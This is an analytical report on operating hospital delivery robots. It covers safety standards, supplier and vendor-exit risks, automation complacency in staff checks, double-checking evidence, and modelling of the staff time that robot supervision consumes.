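The standard for operators is ISO 31101, *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023). It is in its first edition, and Japan adopted it unchanged in March 2026 as JIS Y 1001:2026, replacing its own 2019 standard. Its listed uses include carrying goods to hospital patients. According to *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), no earlier international standard on safe operation was aimed at businesses that use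 service robots.

Under ISO 31101, the organisation that provides the service must identify what could go wrong and why. METI gives the example of a robot hitting someone because of worn brakes or poor maintenance. The organisation must assign responsibilities, train its staff, plan changes, prepare for emergencies, audit itself and correct what it finds. ISO also suggests safety measures to track, such as the number of near misses and emergency drills. The organisation should therefore record a robot's collision with an empty trolley, even though nobody was hurt.

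The maker has to tell the operator the limits within which the robot is safe. These include where it may run, what training people need, what maintenance and inspection the robot needs, and how long its safety functions will last. The operator is then expected to tell the maker what it learns about safety in practice. If a hospital finds that the brakes wear out in half the expected time on its ramps, the maker needs to know, because the same could happen at other hospitals with ramps.

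Under the standard, a trial counts as a service, so a hospital that wants to conform can't put off the safety work until it decides to buy. A maker that lends a robot for free has the same responsibilities as one that charges for it. If the organisation that runs the service puts the robot system together itself, for example by adding a new drawer unit, it takes on the duties of a supplier for that work.

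Neither standard is specific to hospitals. Ahn and colleagues found that many of the standards relevant to highly automated hospitals come from broader fields, such as information technology, and may not fully suit hospitals. They proposed new standards for robots, including those used for delivery and disinfection. Until such standards exist, each hospital has to decide for itself how to clean, for example, a robot's drawer that has held blood samples.

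### When the supplier looks after the robot

PYMNTS reported that robot makers are renting capacity to hospitals instead of selling them machines. Serve Robotics (2026) counted nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospital facilities when it agreed to buy Diligent. That is about four per hospital, so the yearly income Serve expects from each hospital works out to very roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per robot.

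Under a rental contract that includes maintenance, the supplier services the robot, replaces worn parts and installs updates, which suits a hospital with no robot engineers. A supplier on a fixed fee loses money when a robot keeps breaking down, so it has a reason to keep the robot reliable. But it also saves money each time it puts off a service visit, and the hospital may not notice for months.

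ISO 31101 gives overall responsibility, including for safety, to the organisation that plans and provides the service. That organisation can hire another to operate the robots, and the operator is then responsible for running them safely. When a hospital rents a robot, it isn't obvious whether the hospital is the provider or the operator. If the hospital plans the routes and sends the robot on errands, it looks like the provider. If a supplier chooses the robots, plans the missions and sells completed deliveries, the supplier has a good claim to be the provider. Several organisations can meet the standard's requirements together as long as they leave none out, so the contract should name who is responsible for each row of the maintenance table.

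Even if the supplier does all the maintenance, the hospital should verify some things itself:

- **The robot on the ward:** its serial number should match the service record, especially after the supplier has swapped a broken robot for a loan machine.
- **The safety functions:** hospital staff should test the emergency stop and the drawer locks themselves, because they will be there when these fail.
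- **The service visits:** the hospital should receive the measurements and a list of replaced parts, since a note that the service is complete doesn't show what anyone did.
- **The software:** the hospital should know the current version and get notice of changes, with a right to postpone those that aren't urgent.

### When a supplier leaves the business

The first Moxi robots stand on a wheeled base from Fetch Robotics, an American company that made mobile robots mainly for warehouses. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch in 2021 for about $290 million. On December 9, 2025, Zebra told the American financial regulator that it would "dispose or exit" the robotics business, according to Logistics Matters' *Zebra Technologies to dispose of robotics business* (2025). Crowe (2025), in *Zebra Technologies winding down Fetch-based mobile robot group*, reported that most of the robotics staff would leave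 by the end of that month and that about a quarter would stay until March 2026 to look after robots already in use.

Skild AI (2026) announced on April 15 that it had bought the division. Customers may therefore have gone some weeks without knowing who would support their robots. Skild plans to support the existing machines and sell new ones, but Oitzman (2026) noted in *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* that it was unclear whether Skild would develop the Fetch base further, or how many of the people who knew it remained. Skild bought the business for its warehouse work, so a hospital's needs may not come first.

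None of these reports describes a hospital where Moxi stopped working as a result. Diligent was the intermediary between the hospitals and Zebra, and may well have had its own parts and engineers. But The Robot Report described Diligent as one of the customers left in limbo, and Diligent now says it designed Moxi 2.0 to work with the Fetch base or a different one. In the same period, Serve bought Diligent, which had raised more than $100 million from investors, for $29 million.

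A hospital that checked only the company named on its contract would have missed most of this risk. Before it signs, it should ask who makes the base, the battery and the arm, and how long each company has promised to supply parts. It can also ask the supplier to leave a copy of the software with an independent third party, who would release it if the supplier closed. That helps only if someone else can maintain the software, and there may be no one outside the supplier who can replace its remote operators at short notice.

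A hospital that rents its robots is still at risk when support for them ends. It can stop paying, but it may have to return the robots within weeks and find porters to do their work. A hospital that owns its robots can keep them running until they need a part that is no longer made.

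## Do people notice when the robot gets it wrong?

A robot that is working properly can still bring the wrong bag, and a person then has to notice the mistake. This may become harder as robots become more reliable. A nurse who has found the right item in the drawer 300 times in a row will reasonably expect it the next time, so she may not read the label closely. Psychologists use the term automation complacency when people check a machine less carefully because it is usually right. A related problem, automation bias, occurs when someone follows a machine's advice or report even though other evidence contradicts it.

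No published study seems to have measured how often hospital staff miss a delivery robot's mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on computer advice and studies of nurses who check each other's medicines.

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the review that brought the two problems together, explains both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people are multitasking and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. A nurse with five patients and a robot will look at the patients, which is usually the right choice. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it, so a sign on the drawer telling nurses to check carefully would probably do little.

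Automation bias can lead people to do nothing when they should act, or to do the wrong thing. If a tube of blood goes missing and the system gives no warning, a nurse may not look for it. If the screen shows that an antibiotic arrived, she may decide not to ask for another dose, even though the counter in front of her is empty.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%, which shows that long experience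 isn't enough protection. These figures don't predict what would happen in practice, because the product was a simulation and made far more mistakes than a hospital should accept.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, found a smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may be one reason why wrong feedback lowered accuracy less, though the images and participants were also different.

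In a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and nine doctors read short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). On average they trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they often accepted them anyway. A nurse's doubts about a robot may likewise be too weak to make her check what it has done.

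The participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they could see that it was often wrong. But this was an online exercise with no real patients, and diagnosis isn't most nurses' job. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so participants may have given some of the wrong answers simply because they didn't know the right ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also found that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. Staff can see a box of dressings on the counter, but they would have to phone to check that a tube of blood had reached a laboratory two floors down. If the same pattern holds for robots, staff will rely on the robot's report most when they can't see the item. The review also found that explanations of an AI's output don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong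 advice. Staff may therefore find it harder to doubt a robot that fluently explains why it has reported a task as finished.

### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

An experiment at MIT came closer to a nurse working with a robot. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay and colleagues (2018) studied the decisions a resource nurse makes when assigning nurses and rooms to patients on a labour ward. They trained software on about 3,000 decisions made by seven resource nurses in a simulated ward.

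The software gave good advice by recommending the assignment it ranked highest. The researchers produced bad advice by reversing the ranking. Some of the bad advice was impossible to follow, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room, and some was possible but poor, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already looking after others.

Another 24 nurses and doctors played four ten-minute rounds of the simulation. A computer gave the advice in some rounds and a robot did in others. The robot stood in one place and gestured as it spoke. In every round, the advice also appeared as text on the screen. The participants had to accept or reject each suggestion, and nobody told them whether they were in a round with good or bad advice.

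| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Bad advice accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

The differences between the robot and the computer could easily be due to chance, so they are not evidence that a machine with a face and arms made nurses and doctors much more obedient.

The robot's body may have affected how people responded when the quality of the advice changed. Some participants had two rounds of bad advice first, and in the second round they accepted 4 of 60 bad suggestions from the computer. Others had two rounds of good advice first, and when the bad advice began, they accepted 9 of 51 bad suggestions from the computer. This difference is consistent with a run of good advice making people less careful. With the robot, the difference was smaller: the first group accepted 5 of 52 bad suggestions and the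 second accepted 7 of 49.

Gombolay and colleagues counted this in the robot's favour, but a handful of decisions could change the result. The increase for the computer was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). A two-sided test, which the researchers used for their main comparisons, would give about 0.07, above their own threshold of 0.05. Another of their tests gave a stronger result but relied on the same few decisions.

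When the computer gave bad advice, participants also became more suspicious of it and found it more deceptive, but their ratings of the robot changed less after it gave bad advice. The researchers welcomed this tolerance because every service robot will sometimes make a poor suggestion. It is less welcome when staff have to supervise a robot, because they ought to become suspicious quickly when deliveries start going wrong.

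The experiment tested how people judged a robot's advice, not how they checked its finished physical work. Participants could reject a suggestion because the simulation showed that the room was occupied, but a nurse on a real ward can't see whether a robot left the right tube in the laboratory. An occupied room is also easier to spot than a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which may help to explain why the MIT participants accepted only 11% of the bad advice, while those in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half. The robot technology is about a decade old, and nurses might respond differently to a newer robot that moves around the ward and holds a conversation.

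### When one nurse checks another

Hospitals often require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and looks at the medicine herself before she learns what her colleague concluded. In a primed check, she already knows her colleague's answer. Her colleague might hold up a syringe and say, "This is the five millilitres for bed 4, can you sign?" The second nurse then only has to agree, and she may see what she expects.

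Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

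| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit of signatures might have shown a compliance rate of about 93% at this hospital. The observers found that nearly all of those checks were primed, and the required checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking would have worked better.

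For the other 1,577 doses the second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a colleague looks harder when a nurse asks for a check because something bothers her. But careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway, so this doesn't prove that the checks prevented errors.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that nurses on children's wards used primed checks because they were short of staff and time. Some also saw little point in checking a familiar medicine again. One nurse asked why she should go through the whole process when the dose had been right on Wednesday. She was probably right about that dose, and a nurse who assumes the robot has brought the correct bag is usually right too.

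Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse being free. They also point out that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful. The evidence that double-checking prevents errors is thin. An earlier review they cite found only three good studies, and only one showed a significant link with fewer errors.

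Rank should matter less with robots, because a nurse doesn't have to worry about offending one. But the robot's report is often the first thing a checker sees. A technician who reads "six tubes delivered" before looking in the drawer is doing a primed check, even if nobody else is there. The odds from the Australian hospital don't apply to robot deliveries, because preparing a child's medicine is a very different job from receiving a box. The warning about signatures still applies, since a technician can click "received" without counting the tubes.

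### How many errors would a second check catch?

This invented example shows why the source of a check matters. Suppose a hospital's robots carry out 40 missions a shift and one mission in 200 contains an error. Someone checks every mission and catches 80% of the errors. Over 100 shifts:

1. The robots carry out 100 × 40 = 4,000 missions.
2. They make 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20 errors.
3. The checker catches 80% of the 20, which is 16, and misses four.

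The hospital now adds a second checker, who also catches 80% of the errors she could detect from the evidence she has. If she looks at the items themselves and her check is independent of the first, she catches 3.2 of the remaining four errors on average, leaving 0.8 per 100 shifts, or four in 500.

Suppose instead that both checkers look at the same screen. Three of the four remaining errors got past the first checker because the screen wrongly showed that everything was in order, so the second checker can't find them either. She has an 80% chance of catching the fourth, so on average 3.2 errors remain.

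| Arrangement | Errors missed per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| No check | 20 |
| One check | 4 |
| Two checks using the same screen | 3.2 |
| Two independent checks | 0.8 |

In general, the number of missed errors is:

missions × error rate × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here *a* is the share of errors that the first check catches, and *b* is the share of the remaining errors that the second check catches. With a shared screen, *b* is only 20% in this example, rather than 80%, because most of the remaining errors don't show on the screen. If the screen hid all four, the second check would catch nothing and *b* would be zero.

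At 30 seconds per mission, the second check would take about 33 hours over the 100 shifts, whether it uses the shared screen or is independent. That is roughly 42 hours for each additional error caught with the shared screen, compared with about ten hours for an independent check.

Even the assumption that one check catches 80% of errors may be optimistic. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which hospital staff looked for planted errors. Only 55% of participants noticed the wrong drug, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. If a check of the robot's work caught 55% of errors, nine of the 20 in the example would get through.

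A checker in the example would also see very few errors. About 82% of shifts would have none, and the average checker would go five shifts between errors. Someone who has seen no errors since last week may well check less carefully, which would also lower the catch rate.

### What might keep people alert

The best remedy is probably to give the checker independent evidence and ask for her answer before showing her the robot's. A laboratory technician could count the tubes and enter the number before seeing how many the ward had sent. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's were less easily misled. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends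 the same order for clinicians but doesn't test it.

Counting first takes the technician a little longer, and she has to recount whenever the numbers differ. She may also see the expected number on the request form, and would then again be checking with that number in mind. A barcode scan avoids this problem because software makes the comparison, whatever the technician expects. But a second scan of the same label isn't independent evidence, and neither is the output of failure-detection software that shares the robot's camera.

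Having a second person check takes a lot of staff time. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, double-checking 40 robot missions in a shift would take more than four hours. Most robot deliveries need a much shorter check, but a hospital still wouldn't have enough staff to double-check every delivery of gloves. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations, and the same policy seems sensible for robots.

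Random audits can help in a different way from an end-of-shift review of sample missions, because an auditor can watch whether the technician counts the tubes or just clicks. Zhao and colleagues found reports that reminders, education with feedback, and audits based on barcode records made nurses more likely to do their double-checks. The evaluations were few and inconsistent, though, and nurses who double-check more often don't necessarily catch more errors. Technicians will also check more carefully than usual when an auditor is standing next to them.

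Audits are a slow way to find out how many errors people miss. In the example with one checker, an auditor who re-examined one mission in ten and made no mistakes would find a missed error every 250 shifts on average, or about every four months with two shifts a day.

The hospital can get an answer sooner by deliberately putting a wrong item in a robot's drawer and recording whether anyone notices. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planting one error every five shifts would also double the number of errors that checkers encounter in the example, which might help them stay alert.

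An item planted to test the checkers could reach a patient, so a hospital should use dummies, such as a tube of coloured water with a test label, and never a real medicine. Someone has to know where each dummy is and collect it if the checker misses it. The tests also take up staff time, since a technician who finds a strange tube may spend ten minutes phoning wards about it. Staff may resent being tricked, especially if they expect to be blamed for missing a dummy.

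The opioid exercise suggests that planted errors can also show which steps people skip. Participants carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps assessed. Hospitals can learn more about what to fix from the skipped steps than from a catch rate alone. But the exercise was a simulation about medicines, and there seem to be no published trials of planted errors with hospital robots.

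Hospitals could also rotate the checkers, so that nobody watches the same robot for months. A new checker may question things that her colleagues have stopped noticing. But she knows less about the robot, so she may miss a problem that a regular checker would recognise at once, and every change adds another handover. The closest evidence comes from *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which notes that giving the operator back control from time to time can prevent complacency. Rotation may not have the same effect, because a new checker still only watches the robot instead of doing the task herself.

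For a delivery robot, the equivalent would be to have porters carry the specimens on one randomly chosen shift a week. They would find out whether the drop-off point is awkward or the labels are hard to read, and they would stay in practice for when the robot breaks down. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies seldom mentioned the loss of such skills and hadn't tested it systematically over time. If the robot normally covers 14 shifts a week, the hospital would lose about 7% of the robot's work, and nobody has shown that the porters would notice more errors on the other 13 shifts.

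## How much staff time does supervising robots take?

Counting tubes, phoning about a missing sample and pushing a stuck robot out of a doorway all take time, and hospital staff do most of this work. A robot saves labour only if it frees more time than this work takes, but researchers have paid much more attention to the time freed. The most detailed attempts to include the time staff spend helping robots are two computer models from October 2026, and both rely on assumed values for how much help a robot needs.

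### What hospitals have measured

The biggest estimate of how much staff time robots could save comes from China. In *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 199 papers and patents and listed 26 nursing tasks that a robot could do or help with. About 72% of the robots in these sources were still designs, and only 16% were in use. They then used timings of nurses' work with 7,073 patients, which survey teams had recorded in 2016 on 72 wards in six large hospitals. The average patient received 139 minutes of direct nursing a day, and the 26 tasks took up about 87 of those minutes, or 62.37%.

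Song and colleagues conclude that robots would cut the nursing workload by that percentage if hospitals used them. This conclusion is much too strong, because they didn't test a robot on any of the wards and the figure assumes that a robot takes over every task completely. They didn't subtract the time staff would spend loading the robot, watching it or helping it when it gets stuck.

The figure also depends heavily on ward rounds, which took almost 32 minutes per patient per day. If nurses kept doing their own rounds, the share would drop to just under 40%. Another eight minutes went on psychological and social support, which few hospitals would want to hand over entirely. Delivering medicines and other items, the job that most hospital robots do, took 1.9 minutes per patient per day. A robot that took over all deliveries on a ward with 30 patients would therefore save 57 minutes a day,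 minus the time staff spent on the robot.

Nurses also walk a lot between tasks. In *Bridging between clinical nursing practice and robotics*, Komagata, Sasaki and colleagues describe how a researcher shadowed ten nurses through day shifts without any robots at a 200-bed hospital in Tokyo in 2023. The nurses averaged 83 trips around the ward per shift, which took 46 minutes in total, or about 33 seconds a trip. A nurse would need longer than that to call a robot and take something out of its drawer, so a robot can't save time on most of these trips. It is more likely to save time on long trips to the pharmacy or the laboratory. The researchers interviewed six of the nurses, who all wanted a robot to take over their record-keeping. None of them mentioned the walking.

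*First Integration of a Service Robot and a Communication Application* (Warmbein and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a delivery robot used together with a messaging app in a German hospital. The robot, JEEVES, came from the hospitality trade. It fetched and delivered things on a nuclear medicine ward so that staff would have less contact with patients who give off radiation. The researchers looked at walking distances, stress and radiation doses. The project's *Study protocol for the implementation and evaluation of a digital-robotic-based intervention* sets out a plan for observers to record walking distances and non-care activities, and for workload to be measured with a questionnaire based on the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people how demanding they found their work.

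None of the three main measures is adjusted for the time staff spend helping the robot. A nurse who stands beside a stuck robot for five minutes adds nothing to her walking distance, so the distance could fall while the time she spends on errands stays the same. Warmbein and colleagues write that the technology worked well and gives a first indication of where it might relieve staff, but that more research is needed to establish cause and effect. A robot might be worth having on this ward even if it saved no time, since a nurse who makes fewer trips to a radioactive patient should receive a lower dose of radiation.

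Before the trial, which they describe as a six-month pilot, Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) interviewed 12 people involved in nursing at two German hospitals. The interviewees could imagine the robot fetching drinks, dressings and laboratory samples. Some worried that it would create extra work, such as teaching patients how to use it. Interviewees also mentioned doors that don't open automatically and corridors where the robot might be in the way. The interviews ended in March 2021, so these were only expectations, but each of these problems could take up staff time that a study of walking distance would miss.

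The extra work a robot brings can differ between wards in the same building. Mutlu and Forlizzi showed this in *Robots in Organizations* (2008), an early study based on observing and interviewing staff at a hospital with a delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborns, fitted the robot into their routines. On the medical units, where patients were sicker, staff had little patience for its interruptions, and the robot kept running into traffic and clutter in the corridors. Many staff there felt that it made more work than it saved. The study doesn't report minutes of staff time per mission, but the difference between units is a good reason to distrust any single figure for a whole hospital.

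### Simulating 33,079 deliveries

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, built a simulation in which helping the robots takes up the time of the people who would otherwise carry items. They started from a real record of 33,079 transport requests made over 92 days at the University Medical Center Freiburg. The record contains the time of each request and the item's location and destination. It doesn't contain what the item was, how urgent it was, who carried it or when it arrived, so the researchers made assumptions about all of these.

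In the main scenario, 84% of the items are specimens, a share taken from event counts in MIMIC, a public database of hospital records. Every specimen is urgent and must arrive within 25 minutes. Seventeen transporters, who are porters, not nurses, cover the day in three shifts. They walk at 72 metres a minute, while the robots drive at 54.

When a request comes in, a dispatch rule decides whether a person or a robot gets it. An urgent request goes to a robot only if:

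- a robot is free,
- no transporter is free, and
- the robot's estimated trip fits within the deadline.

For non-urgent requests, the rule also requires enough work queued for the transporters, no long queue for charging or cleaning, and one robot left in reserve.

Once a robot has a job, it needs a transporter to load it, and this request joins the same queue as all the others. The simulated hospital therefore uses its robots exactly when nobody is free to load them. A real hospital could avoid this by having laboratory or ward staff load the robots, as many do, but that takes up their time instead.

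The researchers assumed these amounts of help for a specimen mission:

| Help from a transporter | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Loading | 1.0 |
| Coordination, such as arranging the handover | 2.1 |
| Receiving | 0.8 |
| Help with cleaning the robot afterwards | 2.0 |
| Rescue after a failure (12 minutes, in 2% of missions) | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.1 |

A transporter who carried the specimen over a route of average length would need about 9.6 minutes, with 7.8 for the journey and 1.8 for handling. So even in theory the robot saves only about three and a half minutes per mission, without counting any time the transporter spends getting to the robot. A small change in the assumptions could remove or double this saving. For instance, if the robot didn't need cleaning after every specimen, it would save five and a half minutes.

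Siwek and Świetlicka ran the simulation 30 times for each fleet size, with 30 measured days in each run. Idle time and support are in minutes per 100 beds per day, and idle time counts only in blocks of at least ten minutes:

| Robots | Late or incomplete | Urgent requests late | Idle time | Robot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.60% | 3.79% | 2,068.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.83% | 4.21% | 2,059.7 | 29.4 |
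| 2 | 6.98% | 4.62% | 2,056.8 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 7.42% | 5.44% | 2,052.7 | 100.1 |

With two robots, late or incomplete requests rose by 0.37 percentage points, calculated before rounding. Freiburg had about 360 requests a day, so this would mean one or two more late or incomplete requests daily. Per 100 beds, supporting the robots took 56.4 minutes a day, and the transporters' idle time fell by 11.5 minutes. The model hospital has a nominal 200 beds, so the daily totals are about 113 and 23 minutes. At six minutes of help per mission, the two robots together would have made only 18 or 19 deliveries a day.

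Idle time fell slightly, by about half of one per cent, which is surprising because the robots took over some of the transporters' deliveries and should have given them more free time. Time spent loading a robot even counts as idle, because the measure leaves out robot support. Most likely the transporters had more idle time in total, but in pieces too short to count. If loading a robot delays a transporter's next delivery by a few minutes, that delivery may interrupt what would have been an idle quarter of an hour.

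The later part of the paper uses a more realistic model. Transporters have to walk to each item before carrying it, the nearest free person gets the job, and supporting a robot counts as work. A two-minute support task in the middle of a 20-minute break therefore leaves two nine-minute breaks, neither of which counts. The model also has many more staff, either 62 or 125 transporters a day.

This version didn't show a reliable benefit from robots either. Across 24 combinations of staffing, deadlines, item types and lift capacity, the rule with two robots changed the share of late requests by between -0.16 and +1.36 percentage points. A second rule, which compared how quickly a robot and a person could do each job, also produced no clear gain.

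In the simulation, the number of lifts mattered far more than robots. In one scenario with high staffing and no robots, 55% of requests were late or incomplete with two lifts serving the whole network, compared with 3% with four. A hospital with slow deliveries should therefore look at its lifts before buying a robot. The size of this effect is also a reason to be cautious about the simulation, since nobody knows which number of lifts comes closest to the real Freiburg.

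Siwek and Świetlicka's model shows that a robot can complete nearly all its missions and still slow a hospital down if the people who load it also carry everything else. They say they haven't checked the model against real delivery times or staff movements, so their result doesn't prove that delivery robots waste time.

### Why an idle porter isn't a spare nurse

Even if the simulation had shown two robots giving the transporters an extra hour of free time, the hospital would not have gained an hour of nursing. A transporter can't give an injection or assess a patient in pain, and he may be waiting in the basement when a nurse upstairs needs help.

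The length of each free period matters too, because a free hour might let a hospital send a porter to help with patient transfers, while sixty separate minutes over a day are of little use. Siwek and Świetlicka chose ten minutes as their minimum block to make the comparison possible, and they don't claim that this is long enough for any particular piece of care.

Robots can indirectly save nurses time by making deliveries so reliable that nurses no longer go down to the pharmacy themselves. The transporters' schedules don't record those trips, so someone has to observe the nurses to find out whether this happens. Robots can also shift work from porters to nurses, for example if a porter used to bring the medicines and put them in the cupboard, but a robot now waits in the corridor until a nurse comes.

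### A schedule that charges for supervision

The second model from October 2026, described in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi, 2026), deals with nurses directly. The software assigns nurses and robots to wards for each shift and is designed to keep two scores low. One measures uncovered nursing needs and robot jobs, and the other measures the burden of the schedule, including overtime, night shifts and the energy the robots use.

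Three of its rules concern the cost of supervision. The first gives a robot credit only for tasks it carries out. For one ward, one shift and one nursing skill, it is, in slightly simplified form:

Σ(*x* − *φ*) + Σ*αv* + *h* ≥ *H*

Here *H* is the number of nurses the ward needs. Each nurse on duty with the right skill counts as *x* = 1, minus *φ*, the share of her shift set aside for supervising robots. Each completed robot task counts as *v* = 1, and *α* is the fraction of one nurse's shift it saves. The shortage, *h*, is the part of the need that remains uncovered. A robot that is idle all day has *v* = 0 and does not reduce the shortage. For sensitive skills such as intensive care, *α* is zero, so robot deliveries cannot make up for a missing intensive care nurse.

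The next rule caps the number of robots per nurse:

Σ*z* ≤ *ρ* Σ*x*

Each active robot counts as *z* = 1, and *ρ* is the largest number of active robots allowed per nurse on the ward. If *ρ* is 0.5, a ward with four nurses can have at most two active robots. A hospital could set a lower limit for wards with very sick patients.

The last rule reserves nursing time for supervision:

Σ*φ* ≥ Σ*dz*

Here *d* is the share of one nurse's shift needed to supervise one active robot. The nurses can divide this time, up to a maximum share for each nurse. The rule counts this time for every active robot, whether or not the robot gets anything done.

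In an invented example that combines these rules, a ward needs four nurses and has four, plus two robots that each take a tenth of a nurse's shift to supervise. That leaves 3.8 nurses for patients. If the robots complete six tasks between them, each worth 0.05 of a nurse, they add 0.3, and the ward has the equivalent of 4.1 nurses. If they get stuck after one task between them, the ward has the equivalent of 3.85 nurses, 0.15 short of the four it needs and would have had without the robots.

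Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi first tried the model on a small hospital with eight nurses, two wards and two robots. The robots did every job on the list, but the schedule still had a nursing shortage score of 0.78, all of it because the model had set aside nursing time for supervision. The score is weighted by the importance of each ward, shift and skill, so it doesn't mean the hospital was 0.78 nurses short.

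They then compared three ways of planning a larger hospital, with 20 nurses, three wards and three robots. Each plan had to keep the total shortage score at 60 or below:

| Plan | Nursing shortage | Robot jobs not done | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses only | 39.25 | 20.21 | 59.46 |
| Nurses first, then robots | 37.83 | 20.21 | 58.03 |
| Nurses and robots together | 47.26 | 6.44 | 53.70 |

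Joint planning cut the total shortage by almost 10% compared with using nurses only. But the nursing shortage rose by a fifth, and the total fell only because the robots did more of the robot jobs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the hospital weighs late supplies against understaffed wards. The model also has no porters, so nobody does the robot jobs in the nurses-only plan. A real hospital would avoid at least part of the resulting shortage by sending a person.

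For two of the three plans, the solver stopped before ruling out a solution up to about 5% better than the one it had found. The test covered only one invented hospital, and the plans might rank differently in another.

The researchers also tested how much the supervision share matters by halving it and, separately, raising it by half. The shortage score was 82.96 with less supervision, 82.84 with the original amount and 82.56 with more. It makes no sense for shortage to fall when robots need more supervision, but the differences are about as small as the solver's margin of error, as the researchers acknowledge, so a hospital can't use the test to decide how much staff time it can spare for supervision.

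The study used only synthetic data, with no rosters or robot records from hospitals and no measurements of *α* or *d*. The rules are still worth using because they correct two easy mistakes in a business case: giving a robot credit just for being present, and counting a nurse who is busy with a robot as fully available to patients.

### A break-even example

A hospital can do a simpler version of this calculation on paper. The following values are invented. They are for one robot and one eight-hour shift:

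- The robot carries out 24 missions.
- Without it, a member of staff would need 8 minutes for each delivery, including the walk back.
- With it, staff still spend 3 minutes on each mission, to load the robot, unload it and confirm receipt.
- One mission in 20 goes wrong and takes an extra 15 minutes of someone's time.
- Inspection, cleaning and going through the exceptions at the end of the shift take 30 minutes, however many missions there are.

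The staff time saved is:

*n* × (*s* − *m* − *pr*) − *F*

In this formula, *n* is the number of missions, *s* is the minutes for a delivery without the robot, and *m* is the minutes staff spend on an ordinary robot mission. The other terms are *p*, the share of missions that go wrong; *r*, the extra minutes for each of those missions; and *F*, the fixed work per shift.

1. Problems add an average of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 minutes to each mission.
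2. Each mission therefore saves 8 − 3 − 0.75 = 4.25 minutes.
3. Over 24 missions that is 102 minutes.
4. After the 30 minutes of fixed work, 72 minutes remain.

The deliveries save staff 24 × 8 = 192 minutes, but staff spend 120 minutes on the robot, so the real gain is 72 minutes. A supplier who counted only the deliveries could advertise more than two and a half times that. In the scheduling model's terms, the robot relieves staff of 0.4 of a shift and takes up 0.25 of one.

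To break even, the robot has to make 30 ÷ 4.25 missions, or just over seven. Small changes in the values can move this point a long way:

| Change to the example | Minutes saved per shift | Missions needed to come out ahead or even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 8 |
| Staff spend 5 minutes on each mission | 24 | 14 |
| One mission in five goes wrong | 18 | 15 |
| The robot makes only 6 missions | −4.5 | 8 |
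| A delivery without the robot takes 4 minutes | −24 | 120 |

The bottom row shows why short trips are a poor use for a robot. If a person can do the job in four minutes, the robot saves only 15 seconds per mission and would need 120 missions a day to make up for the time spent on its daily inspection. On the 33-second trips in Tokyo, it would lose time on every mission.

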